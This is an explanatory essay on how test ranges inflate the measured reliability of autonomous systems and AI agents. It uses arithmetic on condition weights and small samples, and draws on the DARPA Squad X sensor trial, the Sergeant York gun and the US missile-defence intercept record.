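# Why controlled test ranges overstate the reliability of autonomous systems

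## How a test score relates to reliability in use

Engineers test autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and AI agents in controlled settings before putting them to use. Any such setting is a test range, whether it is a missile range, a closed track or a simulated computer network. An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Its test range is usually a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be separate from real systems. Buyers, regulators and the public tend to read a system's score on a test range as its reliability, which is the share of tasks it completes acceptably under stated conditions. Reliability depends on those conditions, and they are usually easier on a test range than in later use.

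A trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is an extreme case. Its Squad X programme had developed a sensor to detect people approaching a squad in a city. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the trial in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply its algorithm with training data. On the seventh day Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged them to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (300 yards in WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a review of the book). Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

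This is a single trial that an official described to Scharre, who told Task & Purpose that it was no guide to what AI could do in 2023, let alone later. But it isolates the problem well, because six days of walking provided no information about somersaults. Scharre calls this distributional shift, where a system learns from one set of data and then has to interpret something outside it. If DARPA had stopped after a sixth day of successful detections, the score could have been perfect, but it still would not have predicted how the system performed on the seventh.

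### Developmental and operational tests

Military testers have long distinguished developmental tests from operational tests. Engineers run developmental tests to learn whether a design works and to find its faults. Testers run operational tests to learn whether ordinary users can rely on the system in realistic conditions. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section describes an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". According to the National Academies' *Glossary and Acronyms*, developmental testing determines "if and how the system works", and operational testing assesses "when and where".

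The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational tests to use trained operators and a system representative of the one that will go into the field. The tests must also cover the full range of natural and man-made environments, including extremes, and the threats and targets that the department expects during the system's life. These are operational conditions, meaning the conditions a system meets in actual use, in the proportions in which it meets them, and those proportions matter as much as which conditions are included.

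The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) found that reliability estimates for US defence systems were considerably lower in operational tests than in late developmental tests. It also reports that, of 52 systems the Pentagon's operational testers evaluated for Congress between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability threshold and 30% were judged unsuitable, yet the Pentagon cancelled none. These figures cover defence systems in general, most of which have human crews. They also use reliability in the narrower military sense, which falls under "suitability" with maintenance and availability, while mission success falls under "effectiveness". The figures therefore show that easier testing goes with higher scores across a large class of machines, but not how large the difference is for autonomous ones.

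### Four features that raise a score

Four features account for much of the distance between a test range and the field.

| Feature | What it is | How it raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted opponent | An opponent who follows a plan fixed beforehand and does not respond to the system | The system may never face the tactic that would beat it |
| Known target | A goal whose identity, place, timing or form of solution the system or its crew has in advance | Somebody has already done the searching |
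| Instrumentation | Equipment, software and staff added for the test | The additions help the system, or failures go unrecorded |
| Cooperative conditions | Clear weather and daylight; for software, stable networks, working tools and clean data | Hard conditions take up less of the test than of actual use |

An adaptive opponent, unlike a scripted one, watches what the system does and changes methods to defeat it. The Marines, for example, had six days to watch the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that test teams imitate such opponents with simulated adversaries that probe for weak points and adjust as they learn. It also acknowledges that a team's assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Simulated adversaries can only try what their designers thought of or gave them the means to discover.

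Testers usually keep test data secret so that developers can't tune a system to known targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for an independent set of test data that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so it does not cover AI agents built on language models.

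The word "instrumentation" covers several things that distort a score in different ways. (The Pentagon uses it more narrowly, listing instrumentation, ranges, targets and test teams as separate resources.) Some added equipment or software gives the system information it will lack in use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a simulator that provides the complete state of the world, where real observations would be partial, noisy and late.

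When extra staff support a system during a test, such as an engineer who stands by to restart a frozen computer, the score measures the system and the staff together. Those staff may not be there once the system has been sold.

A test score reflects only what the test records. If a delivery robot's log notes only whether the parcel arrived, the robot gets full marks for delivering a crushed one. Drug trials can have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such trials, advises anyone who reads that a trial saw no serious side effects to ask how thorough the methods used to detect them were. Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. Liu and colleagues point out that agents tend to be tuned for accuracy alone, although users also have to wait for results and pay for every call to a paid service.

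### The score as a weighted average

A little arithmetic shows how the mix of conditions drives the score. Let c stand for a condition, such as clear weather or radio interference, and let r(c) be the system's success rate in that condition. Let p(c) be the share of the test that took place in condition c, and q(c) the share of actual use that does. Then:

test score = sum over all c of p(c) × r(c)

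reliability in use = sum over all c of q(c) × r(c)

The success rates are the same in both lines. Only the weights differ. Take a made-up system with two conditions:

| Condition | Success rate r(c) | Share of test p(c) | Share of use q(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Interference | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The test score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. Reliability in use is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. The system performs as well in each type of condition as it did in testing, and the testers made no errors and hid no failures. The drop of 22 percentage points comes entirely from the change in how often each type of condition occurs.

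By the same formula, a test score will understate reliability in use if engineers deliberately test hard cases more often than users meet them. If the testers had run half their trials under interference and users had then met it only a tenth of the time, the test score would have been 67.5% and reliability in use 89.5%.

Real success rates can differ between conditions by as much as the invented ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study of AI agents that receive a request in one language and must fill in the settings of a software tool that expects English. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then entered a value in the user's language, which the tool could not accept. In English, Granite 4.0-H-Small had the lowest error rate of the five models, 4.0%, and GPT-5 had the second highest, 13.5%. In Chinese, Granite's error rate was 40.5%, and GPT-5's was the lowest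 of the five, 28.5%. For a service that gets half its requests in each language, GPT-5 would have a slightly lower error rate than Granite, about 21% compared with 22%. All five are older models, and the absolute numbers will have changed. But a buyer who tested the agents only in English would have misjudged how often they fail and which one to buy.

### When reweighting repairs a score

If the testers kept their results separate by condition, anyone who knows how the system will be used can replace p with q and recover the 67.5%. This can't be done with only the 89.5% total. Armed forces already forecast how their systems will be used. The National Academies describe a document called the operational mode summary and mission profile, which lists the environments and stresses a system is expected to face in the field, the sequence of missions, and the opportunities for maintenance.

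Reweighting can magnify the uncertainty in the least certain part of the data. Suppose the 89.5% came from about 100 trials, ten of them under interference, and the system succeeded in four of those ten. At the usual 95% confidence level, four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. Interference has a weight of one-tenth in the original score, so this uncertainty barely affects the result. If its weight rises to one-half, reliability in use could be from about 54% to 84%, even if the 95% success rate in clear conditions is exact.

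The method also assumes that r(c) is the same on the range and in the field, and instrumentation can break that assumption. Suppose extra equipment helped the system during the test, and without it the success rates are 90% in clear conditions and 30% under interference. Reliability in use is then 60%, which is 29.5 points below the test score. Reweighting removes the 22 points that come from the mix of conditions, but not the 7.5 points that come from the added equipment. Measuring that second part requires testing again without the equipment.

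A condition that the testers never tried is a harder problem. Because p(c) is zero, there is no estimate of r(c), and reweighting the results cannot supply one. The data can only place reliability within a range. Suppose that actual use is 40% clear weather, 40% interference and 20% heavy snow, and that nobody tested in snow. The two tested conditions contribute 54 percentage points. Snow adds between 0 and 20, so reliability lies between 54% and 74%, and more trials in clear weather will not narrow that range much.

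A guess about a system's reliability in a new condition can be wrong if it is based on how hard the condition looks. In Liu and colleagues, all five models made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in Chinese, even though Igbo has far less text online and most people would expect AI agents to do worse in it.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the factors that a military autonomous system may face, including about a dozen for weather and others for terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy. These easily combine into billions to trillions of cases. The guidebook therefore lists "overestimation of the system capabilities" as one risk of testing only in ideal conditions or simple scenarios. It also notes that repeating a test under the same conditions reveals something about the system's variability but very little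 about how it performs under other conditions.

An adaptive opponent also makes the formula less reliable, because the weights q(c) describe how often conditions occur when nobody is choosing them. An opponent who can jam a radio link at will can choose the conditions, and will favour whichever has the lowest r(c). In the two-condition example, reliability then falls towards 40%, the lowest value in the table, whatever the average was. The fall will be partial if jamming is expensive or the opponent has not yet found out that it works. Reliability can also fall below 40%, because opponents can add conditions that nobody listed, as with the cardboard box in DARPA's case. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the military works in an "inherently adversarial environment" and that people can always come up with something new.

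### Small samples and the rule of three

So far we have assumed that the success rates are known. But expensive systems are tested only a few times, and a short run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Suppose a system succeeds in all 12 of its independent trials. If its true success rate were 78%, the chance of such a run would be 0.78¹², or about 5%, and a lower rate would make it smaller. At one-sided 95% confidence, the strongest claim the result supports is therefore that reliability exceeds about 78%. A buyer who wants more confidence has to accept a lower figure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers with small samples, recommends a formula that lets the reader choose the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the same 12 successes support a minimum reliability of about 68%.

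For longer runs, the rule of three is a shortcut. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This works because the chance of n straight successes at a small failure rate f is roughly e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when nf is close to 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the rule on surgeons reporting zero deaths in short series of keyhole operations, and restricted it to n above 30. At n = 12, the rule gives a maximum of 25%, while the exact figure is 22%.

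Under the rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The Department of Defense guidebook says that many of the most serious failures of autonomous systems are very rare and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible. It concludes that testing must continue after the system enters service.

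Both figures, the 78% and the 3/n, hold only for the conditions of the trials. The system described earlier, which succeeds 95% of the time in clear conditions, has a 54% chance of a perfect record if all 12 of its trials take place in those conditions. The 78% floor would then hold in clear conditions but not in use, where the system succeeds 67.5% of the time.

Test runs also count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Twelve runs on one afternoon share the same weather, crew and sensor calibration, so they may amount to far fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence. Testers can easily repeat a task with AI agents, and some report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all k attempts. Repetition measures consistency on the chosen tasks but does not broaden the selection of tasks.

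### Why engineers test in easy conditions first

The strongest reason to test in easy conditions is that failures are easier to diagnose. When a vehicle fails in daylight with everything else held steady, engineers have few possible causes to check. They would learn much less about the cause if it failed at night, in rain, with a new crew and a poor radio link. The National Academies describe the routine that US defence programmes have traditionally followed, "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run the system, trace each failure to its root cause, change the design, and run it again to check that the change has removed the fault without introducing a new one. A scripted opponent suits this last step because the test has to be repeatable. If the opponent improvises, engineers cannot tell whether the second result differs because of the repair or because the opponent did something else.

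Safety is another reason to begin testing in good weather and away from other people, because an autonomous system under development may do something dangerous during the test. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team of experts who examined plans to fly an uncrewed aircraft under the control of a neural network. The mandatory safety reviews were already complete, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

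Cost also favors easy trials, because realistic adversaries need staff and infrastructure, and repeated hostile scenarios wear out test vehicles. Easy trials are also an inexpensive way to screen out weak designs. A system that fails in clear weather will rarely do better in a storm, so a low score in cooperative conditions is usually enough to send a design back. A high score in those conditions is much weaker evidence that the design is ready.

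How long to keep testing in easy conditions is a matter of judgement. In its instruction, the Department of Defense asks programmes to introduce operational realism early, because a fault that appears only in realistic conditions is cheaper to correct while the design can still change.

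## The Sergeant York gun and the US law on realistic weapons tests

The US Army ordered the M247 Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, before anyone had tested it in realistic conditions. The Army wanted a vehicle that could travel with its tanks and protect them from helicopters and low-flying attack aircraft. The Sergeant York had a crew of three and carried twin 40 mm guns on a tank chassis. Radar located the target and a computer calculated where to aim, but a soldier still pulled the trigger. *Sergeant York* (1986), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, puts the planned purchase at 614 vehicles for $4.04 billion.

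The Army wanted the gun quickly, so it gave two contractors, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, 29 months to build competing prototypes with little supervision. It planned to pick the winner after one short test that combined developmental and operational testing, and to start production while the winner finished the design. To limit the risk, it told both firms to use proven components and negotiated fixed prices for the first three production orders. Those orders were due on set dates, regardless of the gun's progress. GAO found that the fixed prices kept costs down but also pressured officials to proceed on schedule so they wouldn't lose those prices.

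### The trials of 1980 to 1984

The two prototypes for the division air defense (DIVAD) programme competed from June to November 1980. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a hostile account, reports that the target drones flew only in straight lines. Ford won the contract, although by the article's count its prototype scored nine hits to its rival's 19 and hit only helicopters, no drone aeroplanes.

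A straight path makes the gun's task much easier. A shell takes several seconds to reach a distant aircraft, so the computer has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Radar can measure the aircraft's position and speed but not the pilot's next turn. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who ran the programme, told the magazine that no computer could handle a "jinking" (swerving) target. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that the contract specifications Ford's own tests had not yet met included the chance of hitting even a non-manoeuvring aircraft.

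A check test that began in November 1981 showed that Ford had not corrected all the faults from the year before. The Army placed its first production order in May 1982 anyway. The Army had also planned a durability trial of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles, but the gun fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles because time was short and its subsystems kept failing. According to Connor, Congress learned from the data sheet only that there had been fewer events than planned.

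In the summer of 1983 testers tried the gun against better opponents. DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983* describes Army and Air Force pilots using enemy tactics over rolling, wooded ground, with electronic jamming. Testers could not shoot at the pilots, and the Army had no drone that could imitate the threat, so the gun fired no live rounds at aerial targets. Testers of anti-aircraft weapons often have to choose between realistic flying by skilled pilots and live fire at drones that may not behave realistically. The Army also had only one prototype, for 11 days, and eight position trackers for up to 15 participants, which were too few to establish accurately where the gun and the aircraft were in relation to each other.

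Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then ordered another test, held at Fort Bliss, Texas, in July 1984. It lasted five days and used three production guns. Ford supplied maintenance, repairs and data processing. Connor reported that the gun hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once, even under jamming. But it had trouble keeping up with tanks, coping with jamming at longer distances and staying in working order. GAO later called the results inconclusive because the conditions were not realistic enough and there were too few trials.

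The same test produced the most serious charge of rigging. Washington Monthly reports that the gun could not find a drone helicopter fitted with one Luneburg lens, a passive device that reflects radar waves back towards their source. Testers eventually fitted four, and the gun scored a hit. According to the magazine, the Army explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone and would reflect more. That is a legitimate reason to use a reflector, so the dispute is over how much reflection the lenses added. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that they added many times more than the difference in size required. GAO's testimony and its 1986 report don't mention the lenses, and the detailed results were classified.

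Two other stories about the gun have weaker support. In one, it mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter. In the other, it swung its barrels towards a stand full of senior officers at Fort Bliss in February 1982. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, used both as examples when warning that not every published story about the weapon was necessarily true. The fan story can be traced to a named reporter, Michael Duffy of Defense Week. According to Washington Monthly, Ford officials rang Duffy to ask him to say "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead, which suggests that they objected more to the mention of a latrine than to the claim that the gun had mistaken a fan for a helicopter.

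### The 1985 tests and the cancellation

The first thorough tests came in the programme's fourth year of production. In a developmental test from December 1984 to May 1985, production guns met 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested, or 87%. But that percentage counts a missing warning sound and a power supply failure equally. The subsystem that powered and moved the gun averaged 36 hours between failures, while the contract required 260. Army evaluators estimated 21 hours between failures for the whole weapon, against a required 37.

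An operational test from April to June 1985 put the gun into simulated battles. Babbitt, Seven and Muckler (1989), in *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*, describe the part at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, in which two forces manoeuvred against each other without live fire. The Army ran the same kind of trial with its existing gun, the Vulcan, for comparison. It would judge the Sergeant York effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36% lower than with the Vulcan. There were 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Four groups of evaluators examined the results:

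| Evaluators | What they counted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | Whole trials, without those in which it judged the aircraft no threat | Effective by the Army's criteria, but too often out of order |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Whole trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
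| The Pentagon's new operational test office | The same data as the Army | Some improvement on the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable for combat |

The Pentagon told GAO that the Army had done a single evaluation, and that the final version used more and better data than the first. Even so, the choice of what to count could change the result from failure to success. The gun's poor availability was less open to dispute. The Army required it to be ready 90% of the time, but the Army's own test agency found it was ready at most 64% of the time. When the agency included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork, the estimate fell to 33%.

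The Army had a reasonable complaint about the simulated enemy. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the gun could reach about 4 km, but helicopter pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to 6 km away and destroy the forces it was protecting. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary, said the Army had pointed out beforehand that the gun could not hit anything at that distance. Ambrose had overseen the gun's development as a vice-president of Ford Aerospace, according to Washington Monthly. The Army also argued that Soviet crews would rarely hit anything from 6 km over Europe's hills and under its frequent cloud. If so, the test gave the tactic too much weight and made the gun look worse than it was. Pentagon officials considered 6 km the current threat and overruled the Army. An enemy who knew the gun's range would have had a reason to stay beyond it whenever weather and terrain allowed.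 The helicopters' distance also did not explain the gun's poor availability.

Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reports that he did so because the gun offered only "marginal improvements" on existing weapons and was not worth the extra cost. Stopping would save $3 billion. Time reported that $1.8 billion had already been spent. Congress had left Weinberger little choice, because it had allowed further money only if he certified that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications.

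### What the law of 1983 requires

In September 1983, almost two years before the cancellation, Congress passed a law creating the office that later judged the gun harshly. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the office) is a civilian appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, so the managers of a weapons programme can't edit the findings before the secretary sees them.

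Besides realistic combat conditions, the US Code's definition of an operational test includes a purpose: to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat when "typical military users" operate it. For major weapons, an assessment that rests only on computer models, simulations or programme documents does not count. In its present form the law also contains rules about who may take part and who decides what to measure. Each addresses some of the four features that raise a test score:

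| Rule for major weapons | Feature it works against |
|---|---|
| The test reproduces realistic combat conditions | Cooperative conditions and scripted opponents |
| Typical military users operate the weapon | Instrumentation, in the form of expert crews |
| The contractor's employees stay out of the test, unless the plan is for them to do the same job in combat | Instrumentation, in the form of extra staff |
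| Contractors who helped to develop the weapon do not set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance | Instrumentation that narrows what gets counted |
| The director approves the test plan in writing beforehand | Potentially all four |
| The director reports to the secretary and Congress before full production | Failures that never reach the people who decide |

In the 1984 test, Ford's staff repaired the guns and processed the data, which is the kind of involvement the rules on contractors are meant to limit. Under the present law, they could take part in an operational test of a major weapon only if the Army also planned to rely on them in combat. No rule covers known targets, so a director who wants crews to search for a target, instead of waiting for one to appear on schedule, has to require it when approving the test plan.

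Someone still has to decide what counts as "realistic", as the quarrel over 4 and 6 km showed. The law gives that judgement to a director who neither designed the weapon nor wants to buy it. The director must report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable, but has no veto. The secretary may proceed after an unfavourable report, as the Pentagon did with the Predator drone.

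GAO also pointed out that the report is due before full production, by which time a programme may already have bought many weapons. The law alone would not have prevented the Army's first two orders for the Sergeant York, which came to 146 guns, almost a quarter of the planned total, at a target price of $789 million. GAO therefore recommended that accelerated programmes also do enough testing before initial production to expose major shortcomings.

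### The dispute over independent testers

The case for independent testers rests partly on a disagreement over the gun's test data. The Army's own test agency, which was separate from the gun's developers, found the gun effective by the Army's criteria, but the outside office looked at the same data and disagreed. In a wider review, GAO found that an anti-radar missile, a cruise missile and the B-1B bomber had also undergone too little operational testing before production. It also found that data sheets for Congress had omitted or misrepresented test results, creating misleading impressions.

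Independent testers can also notice when a specification leaves out the weapon's purpose. DOT&E (2015) gives the example of the P-8, a US Navy aircraft for hunting submarines. Its key requirements included reliability, radios, self-protection and how far it could carry its weapons. The office warned that, in an extreme case, a contractor could meet all of them with an aircraft that could not find and sink a submarine. Ford's warranty on the Sergeant York had the same weakness, because it obliged Ford to correct any failure to meet the specifications in a controlled developmental test but did not cover performance in an operational test.

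The Sergeant York gives some support to critics who say that independent testing delays weapons and adds to their cost. The Army had planned to field the gun in October 1983, but by 1985 it expected to do so in March 1987. One cause was the Pentagon's decision to hold back the third production order until the gun had more operational testing. But GAO lists other causes, including trouble starting production and a budget cut that delayed the first order by about 18 months. GAO says the cut happened partly because officials had too little test information about the gun's performance to justify the money.

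A better comparison is the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army bought under a similar accelerated plan that did set aside time for an operational test of production models before full production. The launcher still entered service in just over six years, compared with an average of about 12 years for seven Army weapons bought in the conventional way. This shows that a realistic test can fit into a fast programme, although the Sergeant York might have taken longer because the launcher was a simpler machine, with no radar and no moving targets to hit.

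Testing was a small part of the expense. Time put the final tests at $54 million, about 1% of the $4.8 billion it expected the programme to cost. Cancelling was expensive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986), Army officials recalled warning Weinberger that an abrupt stop would be uneconomic, and the newspaper described scrap heaps of parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that waste came from building the guns before testing them properly. The critics have a stronger point about the soldiers, who were left with the Vulcan even though the Pentagon's own testers thought the new gun somewhat better. When a weapon falls short of the threat but improves on what troops have, the decision to buy it depends on its price.

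The office has itself tried to reduce delay. In its report for 2018, DOT&E described combining previously separate tests and shortening the guidance for test plans. In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging" and warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

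The office's work is redundant only if the armed services would reach the same conclusions without it, and in 1985 the Army did not. The order did not change the statute, so the smaller staff must still approve test plans and report on results. AI adds to that work because someone independent of the developers has to assemble the unseen test data that the Pentagon's 2024 manual calls for, keep them secret and replace them if they leak.

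## Intercept tests of the US defence against long-range missiles

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the US system for stopping long-range missiles before they reach American territory. Its interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with its own sensors and thrusters that destroys the enemy warhead by colliding with it in space. GMD is much more autonomous than the Sergeant York gun. In a July 2001 test, a person authorised the intercept less than five minutes after the target missile took off, and the system ran by itself for the remaining 25 minutes.

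The Pentagon chose to field GMD in 2004 without an operational test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) explains that the 1983 law clearly requires one only before full production, and the Pentagon was instead putting part of its test equipment on alert. No component had yet flown in a test in the form that would enter service. By 2021 there were 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS.

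### From launch to collision

*An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* (Gronlund, Wright and Young, 2001), a critical review for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), describes the steps of an engagement and gives the Pentagon's timeline for the July 2001 test, IFT-6.

| Step | What happens | Minutes and seconds after the target's launch in IFT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the missile's engines | Before 0:35 |
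| Tracking | Radars follow the missile and whatever it releases, and computers predict the path | From 0:59 |
| Launch | Computers work out when and where to send the interceptor, which then takes off | 21:34 |
| Separation | The kill vehicle leaves its booster, works out its orientation from the stars and receives updates from the ground | 24:11 |
| Picking out the warhead | The kill vehicle's infrared sensors detect a group of objects, and its computer selects one | 28:08 to 29:11 |
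| Collision | The kill vehicle steers into the warhead | 29:42 |

At the end of its flight, the kill vehicle has to turn its antenna away from the ground station to point its infrared sensors at the target, so it can't receive any more updates.

Picking out the warhead is the step an enemy can most easily make harder. A missile releases its warhead along with debris, often a small carrier craft, and possibly decoys. Space has no air to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon decoy travels alongside a much heavier warhead.

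### The record since 1999

*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists 19 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system from October 1999 to March 2019. One more, FTG-12, followed in December 2023. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) of the year to September 2025, lists no GMD intercept attempt in that year. Tests with names beginning with IFT used prototype interceptors, and those with names beginning with FTG used interceptors of the types in service.

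| Kill vehicle | Tests | Intercepts | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 1999–2005 | 10 | 5 | Sensor cooling failed (IFT-4); kill vehicle did not separate (IFT-5, IFT-10); interceptor never took off (IFT-13c, IFT-14) |
| CE-I, 2006–2013 | 4 | 3 | Kill vehicle did not separate (FTG-07) |
| CE-II, 2010–2014 | 3 | 1 | Kill vehicle and radar problems (FTG-06); guidance error in the last seconds (FTG-06a) |
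| CE-II Block 1, 2017–2023 | 3 | 3 | None |

Sources differ on the total. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) reports 12 intercepts in 19 attempts but also lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The discrepancy probably comes from FTG-11, a March 2019 test in which two interceptors were launched at one target and each hit what it was meant to hit. Before that test, the agency had reported 10 intercepts in 18 attempts (Missile Defense Agency, 2018), so it seems to have counted FTG-11 as two intercepts but only one attempt.

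The result of FTG-02, in September 2006, is harder to classify. The testing office, DOT&E, recorded a successful intercept in its review of that year, *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, and noted that hitting the target had not been an objective. But according to Lewis and Grego, the kill vehicle struck only a "glancing blow", so the Missile Defense Agency scores the test as a hit and DOT&E scores it as "no kill". Both can be right, because a kill vehicle can hit a warhead without destroying it, but a working defence has to destroy the warhead.

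| What is counted, 1999–2023 | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's method, with FTG-11 as two intercepts | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Each test once | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Each test once, with FTG-02 as a failure | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Only tests in which an interceptor took off | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Prototypes | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Types in service | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Types in service, with FTG-02 as a failure | 6 of 10 | 60% |

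The success rate also depends on the starting date. Grego and Wright (2018), in *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability*, another UCS analysis, counted four successes in ten attempts from December 2004 to May 2017. They treated FTG-02 as a failure and included the last two prototypes, which never took off. The count for the same period is five out of eight if it covers only the types in service and treats FTG-02 as a hit.

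In 2002 Ronald Kadish, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that interceptors that reached the "endgame", the final homing phase, had hit their targets 22 times out of 25, or 88%. Lewis and Gronlund (2002), in *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's "Endgame Success" Argument*, found six endgame failures that this count had left out. They also noted that 13 of the 25 tests involved the short-range Patriot interceptor and its predecessors, which find and approach their targets differently. For interceptors that work above the atmosphere, including those of earlier programmes, they put the overall success rate at 11 out of 27, or 41%. The endgame figure could help an engineer find the weak part of a design, but it excludes earlier failures, such as those on the launch pad, which also let a warhead through.

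These rates are all imprecise. At 95% confidence, seven successes in ten tests are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, even if we assume that three versions of the kill vehicle are equally reliable.

### What made the tests easier

In the early tests, the mock warhead carried equipment that revealed its position. In IFT-3 and IFT-4 the system relied on a GPS receiver, and in IFT-5 and IFT-6 it relied on a radio beacon that a radar in Hawaii followed. These aids replaced much of the tracking step. GAO accepted that the testers had no other way to track the warhead accurately enough, because the Pacific range lacked a suitable radar in the right place.

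The beacon also made the later steps easier. According to Gronlund and colleagues, the system predicted the collision point in IFT-6 to within about 400 metres. Thirty seconds before impact, the balloon decoy was 5.6 km from the warhead. The interceptor could therefore head for the warhead instead of the whole group of objects, which left the kill vehicle little steering to do. A prototype of GMD's main radar had tracked the warhead for three minutes before the interceptor launched, but the launch still relied on the beacon. Gronlund and colleagues suggest that either the launch plan took longer than three minutes to prepare or the managers did not trust the radar.

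FTG-02 was the first test in which a radar from the deployed system supplied the data for an interceptor's launch plan, so tracking no longer depended on a beacon. Military crews ran everything in that test except the radar, which two contractors and a military specialist set up and monitored.

In the early tests, the kill vehicle and its target approached each other slowly, which gave the kill vehicle more time to pick out the warhead and steer. The planned three-stage booster was late, so the testers used a slower two-stage one. Gronlund and colleagues estimate that closing speeds were as low as half of those in a real engagement. In IFT-6, the kill vehicle began to detect the target about 700 km away and hit it 94 seconds later, which implies a closing speed of about 7.4 km per second. At 10 km per second, it would have had about 70 seconds.

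Later tests largely removed this advantage. FTG-15, in May 2017, was the first test against a target with intercontinental range, and Grego and Wright estimate its closing speed at about 10 km per second. But the target could fly at most about 5,800 km, enough to reach Alaska from North Korea but not Hawaii or the rest of the United States. A missile aimed at Los Angeles would have to fly about 9,300 km and would be faster.

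The defenders' advance knowledge of the target has changed much less. In FTG-15, the operators still knew roughly when and where the target would launch, its path and how it would look to the sensors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions*. This makes almost every step easier, because crews are ready, radars are in useful positions and the computer has a description of the target to compare with the sensor data.

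One of the substitute radars used in FTG-15 may have made the test easier than a real attack. The agency placed a radar on Wake Island to stand in for radars in Japan, and the floating Sea-Based X-band Radar north of Hawaii to stand in for two in Alaska. Grego and Wright agree that the distances were similar to those in a North Korean attack on Alaska. But the floating radar produces much finer detail than the two Alaskan radars, one of which cannot resolve anything smaller than about one metre and the other anything smaller than about five metres. It could therefore have helped to tell a warhead from a decoy when the real radars could not.

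The defenders get some information in advance for safety reasons, since the United States has to warn ships away from areas where rocket stages and debris will fall. Safety doesn't explain why they also need to know what the target will look like. In 2000, DOT&E recommended "pop quiz" tests, in which the defenders would not know which decoys to expect. By 2004 the agency planned such tests for its radars but had scheduled none for the kill vehicle, and GAO reported that the agency was not considering unrehearsed or unscripted flight tests.

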